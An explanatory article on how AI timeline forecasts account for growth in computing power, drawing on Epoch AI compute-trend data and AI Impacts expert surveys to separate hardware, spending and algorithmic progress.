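# How expert forecasts of AI timelines account for growth in computing power

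## What hardware progress means and how experts arrive at AI dates

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of ability. Some forecasters name a single year, while others give a probability for each year. The level varies too, from software that could do all of a company's coding to transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. Reaching any of these levels will take computing power, and the amount available to developers has been growing for decades. So every forecaster assumes, explicitly or not, some rate at which that growth will continue.

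New data on computing power and AI methods can move a forecast by about a decade. The researcher Tom Davidson built a model that originally put artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, in 2040. Computing power and AI methods then both improved faster than Davidson had expected. According to *AI Futures Model* (2025), by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, Davidson's model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s with the newer data. Hardware accounts for only part of that shift.

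### Compute and what makes it grow

Compute is the amount of computation available to AI systems, or used by them. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total FLOP used to train one model. Companies also need compute for experiments and for running finished models, which can take a lot of it. Danny Hernandez, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave an example in *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He said Google had calculated that if perhaps a fifth of searches came in by voice, it would have to double its data centers just to run the speech model. A growth rate for training compute therefore measures something different from a growth rate for all the compute in the world.

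Hardware progress in the narrow sense is improvement in price-performance, the amount of computation a dollar buys. Spending growth is the increase in what developers spend on compute, which makes training runs bigger even when chips do not improve. Algorithmic progress means better methods or data. The research group Epoch AI illustrates it in *The least understood driver of AI progress* with a line on a graph of capability against training compute. A new technique shifts the line to the left, so developers can reach the same capability with less compute, or more capability with the same compute.

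Multiply physical compute by the gain from algorithmic progress since some base year, and the result is effective compute:

effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain

People use "hardware progress" loosely for growth in price-performance, physical compute or effective compute, which can rise at different rates. In a hypothetical example, a lab spent $10 million on a training run last year, and each dollar bought 10^17 FLOP, for a total of 10^24. This year it doubles the budget, buys chips that deliver twice as much compute per dollar, and finds a method that needs half the compute for the same result. Price-performance has doubled, and the new run uses 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times last year's physical compute. Matching the new run with last year's method would take 8 × 10^24 FLOP, so effective compute has risen eightfold.

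Such factors soon become unwieldy, so forecasters often count in orders of magnitude (OOMs), where one OOM is a factor of ten. Multiplying factors means adding their OOMs, so the three doublings in the example, at about 0.3 OOMs each, total about 0.9.

Growth in the 2010s was much more lopsided than in the example. Hernandez and Dario Amodei, also then at OpenAI, found that the compute in the largest training runs rose 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Over roughly the same years, Hernandez measured a 25-fold fall in the compute needed to match AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. Together, these changes multiplied effective compute by about 7.5 million, or 6.9 OOMs. In a later interview, Clearer Thinking's *How quickly is AI advancing?* (2023), Hernandez split the rise in physical compute into a factor of around 40,000 from spending and perhaps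 8 from Moore's law, the historical trend of computation per dollar doubling about every two years. Price-performance therefore contributed 0.9 of the 6.9 OOMs, so an expert who equated hardware progress with better chips would have missed most of the growth.

More compute tends to make models more capable because a developer can use it to train a network with more parameters (its adjustable internal numbers), on more data, or both, which lets the network learn finer patterns. The gains have been regular enough for researchers to describe them with scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's training loss, a measure of its errors, from the compute used to train it. Loss is only an indirect measure of ability. Hernandez described averages over many benchmarks (standard tests) as smooth when plotted against scale, and individual benchmarks as noisy. Still, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated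 in November 2026, reports that training with more compute, power and data has consistently led to better performance. The relationship holds best when the method stays the same. For example, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model.

### Three ways of reaching a date

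Lu (2025), in *The Race to Efficiency*, points out that classical scaling laws start from a fixed compute budget and neglect time. A developer can use them to estimate roughly what performance a compute budget will give, but predicting when AI will reach that performance also requires a view of how budgets, chips and methods will change. Forecasters form that view by direct judgement, by extrapolating from past progress, or with an explicit model of the inputs, and many combine the three.

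**Direct judgement** means that a person weighs whatever seems relevant and names a year. In a January 2023 review of timeline forecasts, Epoch AI put surveys, prediction platforms and the personal views of well-known individuals in this class. Its examples included a 2022 survey of 738 machine learning researchers, with a median of 2059, and Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong track records, with a median of 2043. Neither median comes with a stated rate of compute growth, and respondents may or may not have had one in mind.

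A recent example is Patel (2026), *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November Patel expected it by 2030. The argument begins with signs that AI is already speeding up AI research, and with how fast AI is advancing in mathematics. Compute contributes indirectly, since bigger training runs helped produce the progress that impressed Patel, but readers could not infer a rate of compute growth from the argument.

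Even when forecasters state their compute assumptions, their AI dates may not follow from them. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked superforecasters, people selected for accuracy in earlier tournaments, about future compute prices and spending as well as AI timelines. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* put their compute forecasts into a well-known timeline model and got earlier dates than the superforecasters gave when asked directly. The superforecasters weren't necessarily inconsistent, since they may have distrusted the model, but the gap shows that a late date is weak evidence of a low compute forecast.

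One way to forecast AI dates is to extrapolate from past progress. A forecaster picks a measure, fits a line to it and extends the line to a threshold. A popular measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that an AI completes with a stated reliability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has extended the trend on the assumption that time horizons grow exponentially over calendar time. The AI Futures Project objects that this doesn't account for changes in compute growth. The trend formed while compute was growing quickly, and it could slow if investment, chip production or energy runs short.

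A forecast of AI timelines can have no explicit term for computing power. One example is the simplest method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) for dating the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so good that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The method starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up those engineers, and assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at the threshold. The uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

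The five-month doubling time reflects growth in compute, along with better algorithms, better data and any help AI gave its own developers. None of the three parameters measures compute separately, so the date assumes that combined progress from all these sources continues at its recent pace.

Some forecasters use an explicit model of inputs. They estimate how much compute the target capability requires, project how much will be available each year, and find the year when the available compute meets the requirement. Early versions based the requirement on the human brain's estimated operations per second. The roboticist Hans Moravec used this approach in 1988 to predict AGI in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, each arrived at the late 2020s.

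Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, the model used in the XPT comparison, instead estimates how much compute it would take to *train* something like a brain. It projects the supply of compute from algorithmic progress, falling hardware costs and greater willingness to spend. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* has the same basic structure. It calculates physical FLOP for each year from investment and price-performance, then adjusts for algorithmic progress to get effective FLOP. Users can change any of the inputs. Anyone can look up the growth rate assumed in a model like this and dispute it.

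Estimates of how much computation AI will require are much less certain than estimates of how much will be available. Cotra's estimates of the requirement run from about 10^24 FLOP, at the low end for a human lifetime of brain activity, to 10^52, at the high end for all of evolution. That range spans 28 orders of magnitude, so a modest error in the growth rate of computing power may matter little by comparison.

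An explicit model can also leave compute out. One that Epoch AI reviewed counts the major insights AI has needed so far and assumes that new ones arrive at a steady rate. Another, by Davidson, treats AI research as a series of failed trials and estimates the chance that the next one will succeed. Faster chips don't affect this estimate if each trial is a calendar year, but they might if researchers get more trials as inputs grow.

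The AI Futures Project's own model is a hybrid that uses trends such as time horizons and coding uplift to set the effective compute that an Automated Coder requires, then projects the inputs separately. Users can therefore see the compute that is hidden when the simple calculation uses the same uplift figures.

### When hardware growth is priced in

An AI date accounts for hardware progress when it is based on the growth in compute that one should expect in the future. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, but a forecaster with good reason to foresee a slowdown should assume less.

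Experts often account for only part of the expected growth in computing power. Suppose an expert assumes that training compute will triple every year for five years, but the best forecast is that it will grow fivefold each year. The expert's estimate then includes a 243-fold increase instead of a 3,125-fold one. Measured in orders of magnitude, that is most of the growth (2.4 out of 3.5). Only the missing factor of about 13 can justify correcting the estimate.

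Forecasts that leave out hardware growth give dates that are too late. A researcher might try today's best model, see what it gets wrong, and estimate how long people would need to fix it, assuming that computing power stays at today's level. Hernandez complained in 2023 that public arguments about AI focused on what current models could do, even though people's uncertainty about the next year or two of progress was often 10 or 100 times larger than the gap they were arguing over. Specialists can misjudge progress too. From conversations rather than a survey, Hernandez got the impression that AI researchers expected an efficiency gain of more like 10-fold, when the measured gain was 25-fold.

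The opposite mistake is to add hardware growth to an estimate that already includes it. For example, someone might see Kokotajlo's estimate of May 2028, learn that AI chips offer much more performance per dollar every year, and move the date to 2027. But chips were also improving while the uplift was doubling every five months, so the estimate already reflects their usual rate of improvement. Only an unusual rate would be a reason to change it.

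Either mistake matters more when the forecast date is further off. Several methods in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) put an AI able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers between early 2027 and mid-2028. At the recent pace, training compute would grow only about sixfold by the end of 2027. By 2040 it would grow more than a billionfold, which is hard to imagine anyone paying for, so a forecaster with a date that distant needs a view on when the growth will slow.

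Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher, gave 2040 as his median date for full automation in a debate with Kokotajlo hosted by Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil said they differ mainly over how far AI could improve itself with a fixed amount of compute. Kokotajlo thinks this feedback loop will more likely than not produce enormous gains within about three years, while Erdil puts the chance at 10 to 20 percent. If Kokotajlo is right, new chips will matter rather little once AI has taken over AI research. On Erdil's view, new chips and the growth rate assumed for them probably matter for much longer.

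Checking a date for either mistake starts with measuring how fast compute has actually been growing and comparing that with the growth the estimate assumes. The assumed growth may be hard to find if the date came from judgement or a trend line. Past compute forecasts then give an idea of how far such assumptions tend to miss, and in which direction. The next step is to separate price-performance and spending from algorithmic progress, to avoid counting the same gain twice, and to allow for a possible slowdown. It makes sense to correct the date only after these steps, and only for the growth that the estimate got wrong.

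## Measuring how fast AI computing power is growing

A forecaster who expects larger training runs needs a different growth rate from one who expects more copies of AI at work. Epoch AI, which maintains large public databases on AI chips and models, tracks both kinds of growth and several related ones. Its latest growth rates range from about 1.5 to 5 times a year, so choosing the right series matters more than estimating its rate to the second decimal place.

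| Quantity | Growth per year | Period | What it helps to forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance of AI chips | 1.49× | since 2023 | what a fixed budget will buy |
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× | since 2020 | the size of the largest training runs |
| Cost of training them | about 3.5× | current trend | how long developers can keep paying |
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | since 2024 (roughly 6× in 2023) | additions to world supply |
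| Total installed capacity | 3.3× | since 2022 | all the compute in the world |
| Capacity for running AI agents | 4.6× | one year, to 2026 | how much work finished models can do |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4× | 2023 to 2026 | what one leading developer can use |

### What each series measures

Price-performance, the amount of computing power a dollar buys, comes closest to what people usually mean by better hardware. Epoch AI calculates the average across all spending on AI chips in each quarter, in constant 2025 dollars. Price-performance hardly moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Blackwell, a newer generation of Nvidia chips, came to make up most of new spending. Anyone who fitted a trend line in mid-2024 would have wrongly concluded that computing power had stopped getting cheaper.

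Training compute is a suitable measure for models like Cotra's, which estimate when a developer will be able to afford a training run of a given size. The compute used to train the five largest language models at any time has grown fivefold a year since 2020, for a total increase of about 10,000 times. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent interval of 4 to 6 times a year for this growth rate. It lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

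The next two series cover the whole industry: chip sales in each period, and installed capacity, which accumulates from those sales. Sales surged in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 chip met the demand created by ChatGPT, and have grown more slowly since. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. They may also reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its next generation, Rubin, when its fiscal quarter ended in July 2026.

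Epoch AI estimates that the stock of computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year, faster than recent sales, because the period it covers includes the surge in sales. Suppose the industry sells 1 unit in the first year, then 6, then 15, then 37.5. If no chips are retired, the stock goes from 1 to 7 to 22 to 59.5, growing sevenfold, then 3.1-fold, then 2.7-fold. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth would settle towards 2.5-fold as well. The 3.3 figure is therefore a fair description of past growth but probably too high as a projection.

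Chips also take time to install. By the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million of those were running at that point if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two.

Capacity for inference (running finished models) can grow at yet another rate. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li compares this growth with that of the same chip stock's raw arithmetic speed, which grew only 2.6-fold. A chip generating text spends much of its time fetching the model's parameters from memory, so faster arithmetic alone helps less than one might expect. Li's index therefore also accounts for memory and for communication between chips. The 4.6-fold figure is relevant to forecasts of how many AI agents companies will be able to run, but it would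 be a mistake to use it in a model of training runs.

Company spending shows how much computing power the leading developers can get. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been growing about threefold a year. Capital spending by the big cloud companies, which own most of the chips, has grown by only about 70 percent a year. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, so they have been able to grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share of that compute. Growth in world supply has therefore been a poor guide to growth in the two companies' compute, and vice versa.

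### How much of the growth comes from better chips

Since physical compute is dollars spent times FLOP per dollar, the growth rates of the two multiply as well:

3.5 (cost) × 1.49 (FLOP per dollar) ≈ 5.2

Together, rising training costs and better chip price-performance give a figure close to the fivefold growth in training compute. In orders of magnitude, cost contributes about 0.54 a year and price-performance about 0.17, so better value from chips accounts for roughly a quarter of the growth and higher spending for most of the rest.

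However, the price-performance figure starts in 2023, while the training-compute figure starts in 2020. Over a longer history, Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have improved by about 30 percent a year. At that rate, chips would account for only a sixth of fivefold annual growth on a log scale, and spending would have to rise about 3.8-fold a year to account for the rest. Training costs can also be estimated from FLOP counts, in which case a close match between the two sides of the equation is weaker evidence that the figures are right.

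OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its total computing capacity over several years. It reported about 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures into about 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, which is roughly fourfold growth a year. Spending grew about threefold a year, which accounts for nearly four-fifths of the increase on a log scale. A separate calculation based on training runs gives nearly the same share. The conversion from power to chips depends on assumptions about which chips OpenAI was using, and the 90 percent interval for the end of 2025 runs from 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents.

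The extra money pays for more chips working in parallel and for longer training runs. How much computing it buys also depends on rental prices, because OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly rental price of a GPU, the type of chip Nvidia sells, had risen about 30 percent that year as demand grew faster than supply. Rental prices can rise even in a year when chips offer more computing power per dollar of purchase price.

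The split matters because growth in budgets and improvements in chip price-performance can slow separately. If price-performance stopped improving while budgets kept rising, training compute would still grow about 3.5-fold a year. If budgets stopped rising while price-performance kept improving, it would grow 1.49-fold a year, and a tenfold increase would take nearly six years instead of the roughly 17 months it takes when both grow.

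### Errors that distort the growth rate

People often mistake Moore's law for the growth rate of AI compute. Doubling every two years is about 1.41 times a year, which is close to the recent growth in the price-performance of AI chips, but it leaves out growth in spending on training. Over four years, Moore's law gives a fourfold increase, while the recent trend in training compute gives a 625-fold increase.

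Comparing chip speeds across different number formats can overstate hardware progress. Chips can store each number in 16 bits or in 8, and the shorter format is faster but less precise. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate the cost of training a set of Chinese models on Nvidia's H800 chip. They assume a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second for 16-bit training and 1.513 × 10^15 for 8-bit training, which is 53 percent faster. Comparing an old chip's 16-bit speed with a new chip's 8-bit speed would therefore add about a year's worth of apparent price-performance progress. Some of that gain is real for a developer who can train in 8 bits, but it comes from a change in method as well as from the chip.

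Counting chips can also give a misleading picture of growth in computing power. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, 65 percent more than in the previous quarter. Their combined computing power doubled because the newer chips were more powerful. On average, each was worth about two and a half H100s, compared with a fifth of an H100 for a TPU v5e from early 2023. Epoch AI therefore converts chip counts into H100-equivalents. The conversion uses peak 8-bit speed, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* explains, so it leaves out memory and communication, which matter for inference.

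Peak speed is also more than any real training run achieves. Denain and Wu calculate the cost of a run like this:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that chips deliver in practice. Denain and Wu use a range of 0.15 to 0.35 for most training, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. A run of 10^25 FLOP in 16-bit format would then cost about $12 million at the highest utilization and lowest price, and about $56 million at the lowest utilization and highest price. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores, has even lower utilization because the model spends much of the time generating its attempts. A shift towards reinforcement learning can therefore raise the cost per FLOP even if the chips stay the same.

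The final training run, which produces the released model, accounts for only part of a company's research compute, though many people also treat it as the whole. Before that run, developers pay for experiments at various scales, synthetic data generation and models they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which 9.6 percent went to final runs. They got similar results for two much smaller Chinese companies, which had to publish their accounts when they listed on the stock exchange: 12.3 percent for Z.ai and 22.6 percent for MiniMax. Much of MiniMax's higher share comes from an uncertain estimate for its video models. Without those models, its share would be about 12 percent.

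These figures are shares of spending. The final run's share of the actual FLOP is probably somewhat higher, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than a final run does. The sample is only three companies, but they differ in size, country and business, and each spent most of its research money on things other than the final run.

AI companies also use a large part of their compute for inference, which means running models for customers. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025. It estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and development compute and $2.7 billion on inference that year. If final training runs still took about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2025, they took about a twentieth of its total compute.

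A company can grow its biggest training run faster than its total compute, at least for some years, by giving that run a larger share of the total. If the run grows fivefold a year while total compute grows fourfold, its share rises by a quarter each year. A forecaster who cares about how quickly researchers can test new ideas should look at research compute, which the training-compute trend doesn't measure.

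### How far to trust the fivefold figure

The fivefold rate comes from fitting a line to the training compute of individual models, and it depends on which models are included. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis found that the compute of all notable language models had grown 9.5-fold a year since mid-2017. Many of those models had started small and were catching up with the largest AI systems of other kinds. Among the ten largest language models, growth slowed around mid-2020 to 5.0-fold a year, with a 90 percent interval of 3.1 to 7.3.

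A couple of unusual systems can change the estimated growth rate considerably. Epoch AI found that compute for the ten largest models of any kind grew about 4.2-fold a year after 2018. Including two versions of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, lowered that estimate to 3.3-fold. Those versions used so much compute for their time that growth looks faster before their release and slower afterwards.

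Epoch AI also tested its trend by projecting forward from GPT-3, the largest model of mid-2020, which used 3 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute. Growth of four- to fivefold a year gave 1 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP for March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and 4 to 8 × 10^25 for December 2023, when Google announced Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4 used 2 × 10^25 FLOP and Gemini Ultra 5 × 10^25. Because these figures are also estimates, the test is better evidence that the trend was steady than that the individual figures were right.

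Since then the data have become much thinner. In *AI leaders say they want transparency*, an article for the statistics site Our World in Data, Bachler (2026) notes that most points on the standard chart of training compute are indirect estimates by Epoch AI, which can be wrong by a factor of 30 or more. Half of the models are missing from the chart because researchers can't produce even an estimate, according to Ritchie (2026) in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*. Most of the missing models are frontier models. No company has reported a figure for any model on Ritchie's timeline of leading models, and almost none from the past year has even a crude estimate.

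The companies know how many FLOP went into each model. Ritchie points out that they need these numbers for reporting to regulators and could publish them the same day. Anthropic started publishing some information about its compute in 2026 with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how the company allocates its compute. But allocation figures alone don't show how many FLOP went into a particular model.

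The effect of 30-fold errors on the estimated growth rate depends on their pattern. When computing power grows fivefold a year, a factor of 30 equals about two years of growth. If some estimates are too high and others too low at random, most of the error cancels out when Epoch AI fits a line through many models, but errors shared by recent models would remain. If the latest estimates were all 30 times too high, the 10,000-fold increase since 2020 would be about 330-fold, and the annual rate would fall from 5 to about 2.8. If they were all 30 times too low, the rate would be about 9. Such large, uniform errors are unlikely, but the fitted interval of 4 to 6 doesn't rule them out.

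Missing models are harder to account for. If the unreported runs are the largest ones, true growth has been faster than the chart shows. It could also have been slower, since a new model can use less training compute than its predecessor, as GPT-5 did. If the trend had continued from Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest run would have reached about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026, ten times Grok 4's total, but nobody outside the companies can tell whether such a run has taken place.

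The fivefold figure is therefore a reasonable average for 2020 to early 2025, but it is much less certain for the period since. The more recent evidence is indirect because it doesn't measure training runs. OpenAI's total compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, and spending at the two leading companies has been rising three- to fourfold a year. According to Epoch AI, the size of the largest single AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. A company can always increase training compute faster than this by giving its next model a larger share of its chips, but these figures make fourfold growth at least as plausible as fivefold for the present. Over five years, fourfold annual growth increases training compute about a thousandfold, a third of the increase from fivefold growth.

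## What surveys show about the weight experts give to hardware

Most experts who name a date for advanced AI don't say how fast they expect compute to grow. The most direct evidence of how they think about hardware comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The group asked them about the causes of past progress as well as when they expected advanced AI.

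For three surveys, AI Impacts and its collaborators contacted people who had recently published at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports 352 responses to the first survey, or 21 percent of the people contacted. The second received 738 responses (17 percent). The third, described in *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2023), covered six publication venues instead of two and received 2,778 responses (15 percent). Each person received a random selection of the questions, so any single result rests on far fewer answers.

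### Progress with half the inputs

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) contains the original wording of the question about causes. Respondents imagined that AI had received less of some input over the past decade, then estimated how much less progress in AI capabilities there would have been. Each person answered for three of five inputs. AI Impacts called "progress in AI capabilities" an imprecise concept and told respondents to use their own natural understanding of it.

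For four of the inputs, respondents imagined half as much researcher effort, work on training datasets, funding, or progress in algorithms. The question about computing needed different wording because the cost of hardware falls by a multiple. Respondents read that this cost had fallen by a factor of 20 in ten years, and imagined that it had fallen by a factor of only 5. In orders of magnitude, the imagined fall was 0.7 and the stated one was 1.3, so the imagined fall was a little over half as large. The later surveys gave the period as "the last n years" instead of ten years.

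The table shows the median estimates of lost progress. The later figures come from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

| Input | What respondents imagined | Answers in 2016 | Median loss, 2016 | Median loss, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher effort | half as much | 71 | 30% | 25% |
| Cost of computing | 5-fold fall instead of 20-fold | 64 | 50% | 60% |
| Training data | half the effort | 71 | 40% | 50% |
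| Funding | half as much | 68 | 40% | 35% |
| Algorithms | half the progress | 59 | 50% | 50% |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) charts the 2023 means and medians but doesn't print the numbers. Respondents again thought cheaper computing had mattered most, and researcher effort and algorithms least, but the differences were modest and they thought all five inputs had contributed substantially. Grace and colleagues took this fairly even spread as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the main driver of AI progress.

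Computing came first or joint first in all three surveys. The ranking of algorithms varied much more. They tied with computing in 2016, tied with training data for second place in 2022, and were near the bottom in 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues kept the finding about computing in the journal version, published in October 2025, but dropped the statement about which inputs mattered least. Each input received only 60 or 70 answers in 2016, so a ten-point change between surveys could easily be due to chance.

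The wording of the questions may explain some of computing's lead. If the cost of computing had fallen 5-fold instead of 20-fold, researchers would have a quarter of the computation per dollar, whereas they would have half the money in the funding question. Someone who thought halving either had the same effect would therefore report a bigger loss for computing. In the 2016 survey, AI Impacts also gave two sample answers for computing: 75 percent, for someone who believed progress was proportional to computation per dollar, and 20 percent as an alternative. For data, funding and algorithms, it gave only 20 percent. People's estimates tend to move towards numbers they have just read, so the higher example could have raised the answers for computing.

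Some respondents probably misunderstood the question. In 2023, Grace and colleagues saw many more answers of 0 and 100 percent than they expected, for every input. Taken literally, 0 percent for researcher effort means half the effort would have produced just as much progress, and 100 percent means it would have produced none. Some respondents may have written down the progress that would remain instead of the progress lost, which turns an answer of 20 into 80. If enough people did this, they would pull every median towards 50 percent and make the inputs look more alike than respondents believed.

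The percentages also can't be read as shares of the credit, because the 2022 medians add up to 220 percent. If the five inputs contributed separately and in proportion, halving all of them would reduce progress by about half, so the individual losses would add up to roughly 50 percent. If each input were a strict bottleneck, halving any one of them would halve progress, and the losses would add up to 250 percent. The answers are much closer to the bottleneck case, in which better chips achieve little without data and people to use them.

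The computing item covers only computation per dollar. On Hernandez's figures, effective compute grew by 6.9 orders of magnitude between 2012 and 2018. If a dollar had bought a quarter as much computation, that growth would have been 0.6 orders of magnitude smaller, or about 9 percent. Yet the median respondents thought AI would have made 50 or 60 percent less progress. They could still be right, since capabilities may not rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, and cheaper chips may have encouraged developers to spend more. But many may have been thinking of total compute, including the growth in budgets.

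None of the five items measures the effect of that growth. In the funding item, the budget is half as large in every year, so it still grows at the same rate. When training compute is growing fivefold a year, having half as much is equivalent to a delay of about five months. A researcher could therefore believe that rising budgets drove most AI progress and still give a low answer for funding.

### Why beliefs about the past don't reveal the assumption behind a date

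Even respondents who understood the question perfectly were describing the past decade, so their answers don't show how much their forecasts depend on future hardware. Three researchers might all think AI would have made half as much progress with the slower fall in computing costs. One might name an early date because they expect chips to keep improving, and another a late date because they expect chips to stall. The third might name a date after trying the latest chatbot, without thinking about chips at all.

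A survey could measure how much a person's AI forecast depends on hardware by asking for two arrival dates, one assuming that hardware progresses at its usual pace and one assuming half that pace. The forecast would depend heavily on hardware if the dates were 20 years apart, but hardly at all if they were one year apart. AI Impacts asked about inputs and dates separately, so its questions don't allow this comparison.

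Many respondents had also worked in their area of AI for only part of the decade they were judging. The median in 2023 was five years. Sixty percent said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, and 17 percent said it had been faster in the first. In 2016 the figures were 67 and 10 percent. Growing compute could explain the reported acceleration, but so could an influx of researchers and money.

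### Testing the dates for a stable model

The answers about dates give some idea of whether respondents were using any consistent model. AI Impacts asked some respondents about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others about full automation of labor, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both definitions concern feasibility rather than adoption.

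Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three points, averaged the curves, and found the year when the average reached 50 percent. For HLMI, that year was 2047 in the 2023 survey. Respondents differed widely, and the average combines whatever assumptions they made. So even if each respondent had a definite growth rate for compute in mind, 2047 would not correspond to any single rate.

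AI Impacts' 2023 survey randomly assigned respondents to one of two question formats about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Half named the number of years until HLMI had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible, and half gave the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group's forecast reached a 50 percent chance after 17 years, and the second's after 34. The two forecasts should have been about the same, because the formats are logically equivalent and the groups were chosen at random.

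The 2016 survey had a similar discrepancy. People asked when the chance of HLMI would reach 50 percent gave a median answer of 40 years, but people asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years gave a median of 30 percent. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight.

The 17-year difference is large compared with many corrections one might make for hardware. At Epoch AI's long-run estimate of 30 percent a year, the price-performance of chips would improve more than 80-fold in 17 years. If respondents had calculated their dates from expected growth in compute, a change of format should not have shifted those dates so much.

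**Tasks and occupations.** The gap between the two definitions is wider still:

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI (all tasks) | 50% chance of full automation (all occupations) |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

(AI Impacts first reported the 2022 date for HLMI as 2059, then revised it slightly after improving its data cleaning.)

In 2023, respondents expected full automation of occupations about 70 years after machines could do every task. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or come close. At the median, respondents in 2016 even expected machines to match AI researchers, a single occupation, ten years after machines could do every task.

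Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the gap. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering about full automation, people estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then did the same for an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made automation seem harder. If the computing power a dollar buys grew by 30 percent a year, it would be more than 70 million times greater in 2116 than in 2047. A single forecast of computing power could therefore produce both dates only if full automation required vastly more compute than HLMI, which is hard to reconcile with the definitions.

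The forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. Surveying researchers from more conferences in 2023 doesn't explain the shift, because respondents from the two original conferences gave nearly the same date as the rest. Forecasts for 32 narrower tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later.

ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys, so researchers had good reason to change their minds. Training compute grew at a roughly steady rate during that time, so faster hardware is an unlikely cause. Researchers may instead have concluded that HLMI would need less compute than they had thought. How much less depends on the growth rate they assumed. Moving the date 13 years closer means cutting the requirement by a factor of about a billion if they expected compute to grow fivefold a year, but by a factor of 30 if they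 expected growth of 30 percent a year and nothing else.

A forecast that stays the same is also ambiguous. The forecast date for HLMI moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, while developers greatly increased the compute they used for training. One would expect this result if researchers had foreseen the increase and accounted for it, or if they had never considered compute at all.

In 2016, respondents who did their undergraduate degree in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those who did it in North America expected it in 74. In 2023, respondents from Asia still expected it 11 years earlier than other respondents. Researchers in both regions can look up the same chip prices, so different beliefs about hardware progress seem unlikely to explain the 44-year gap.

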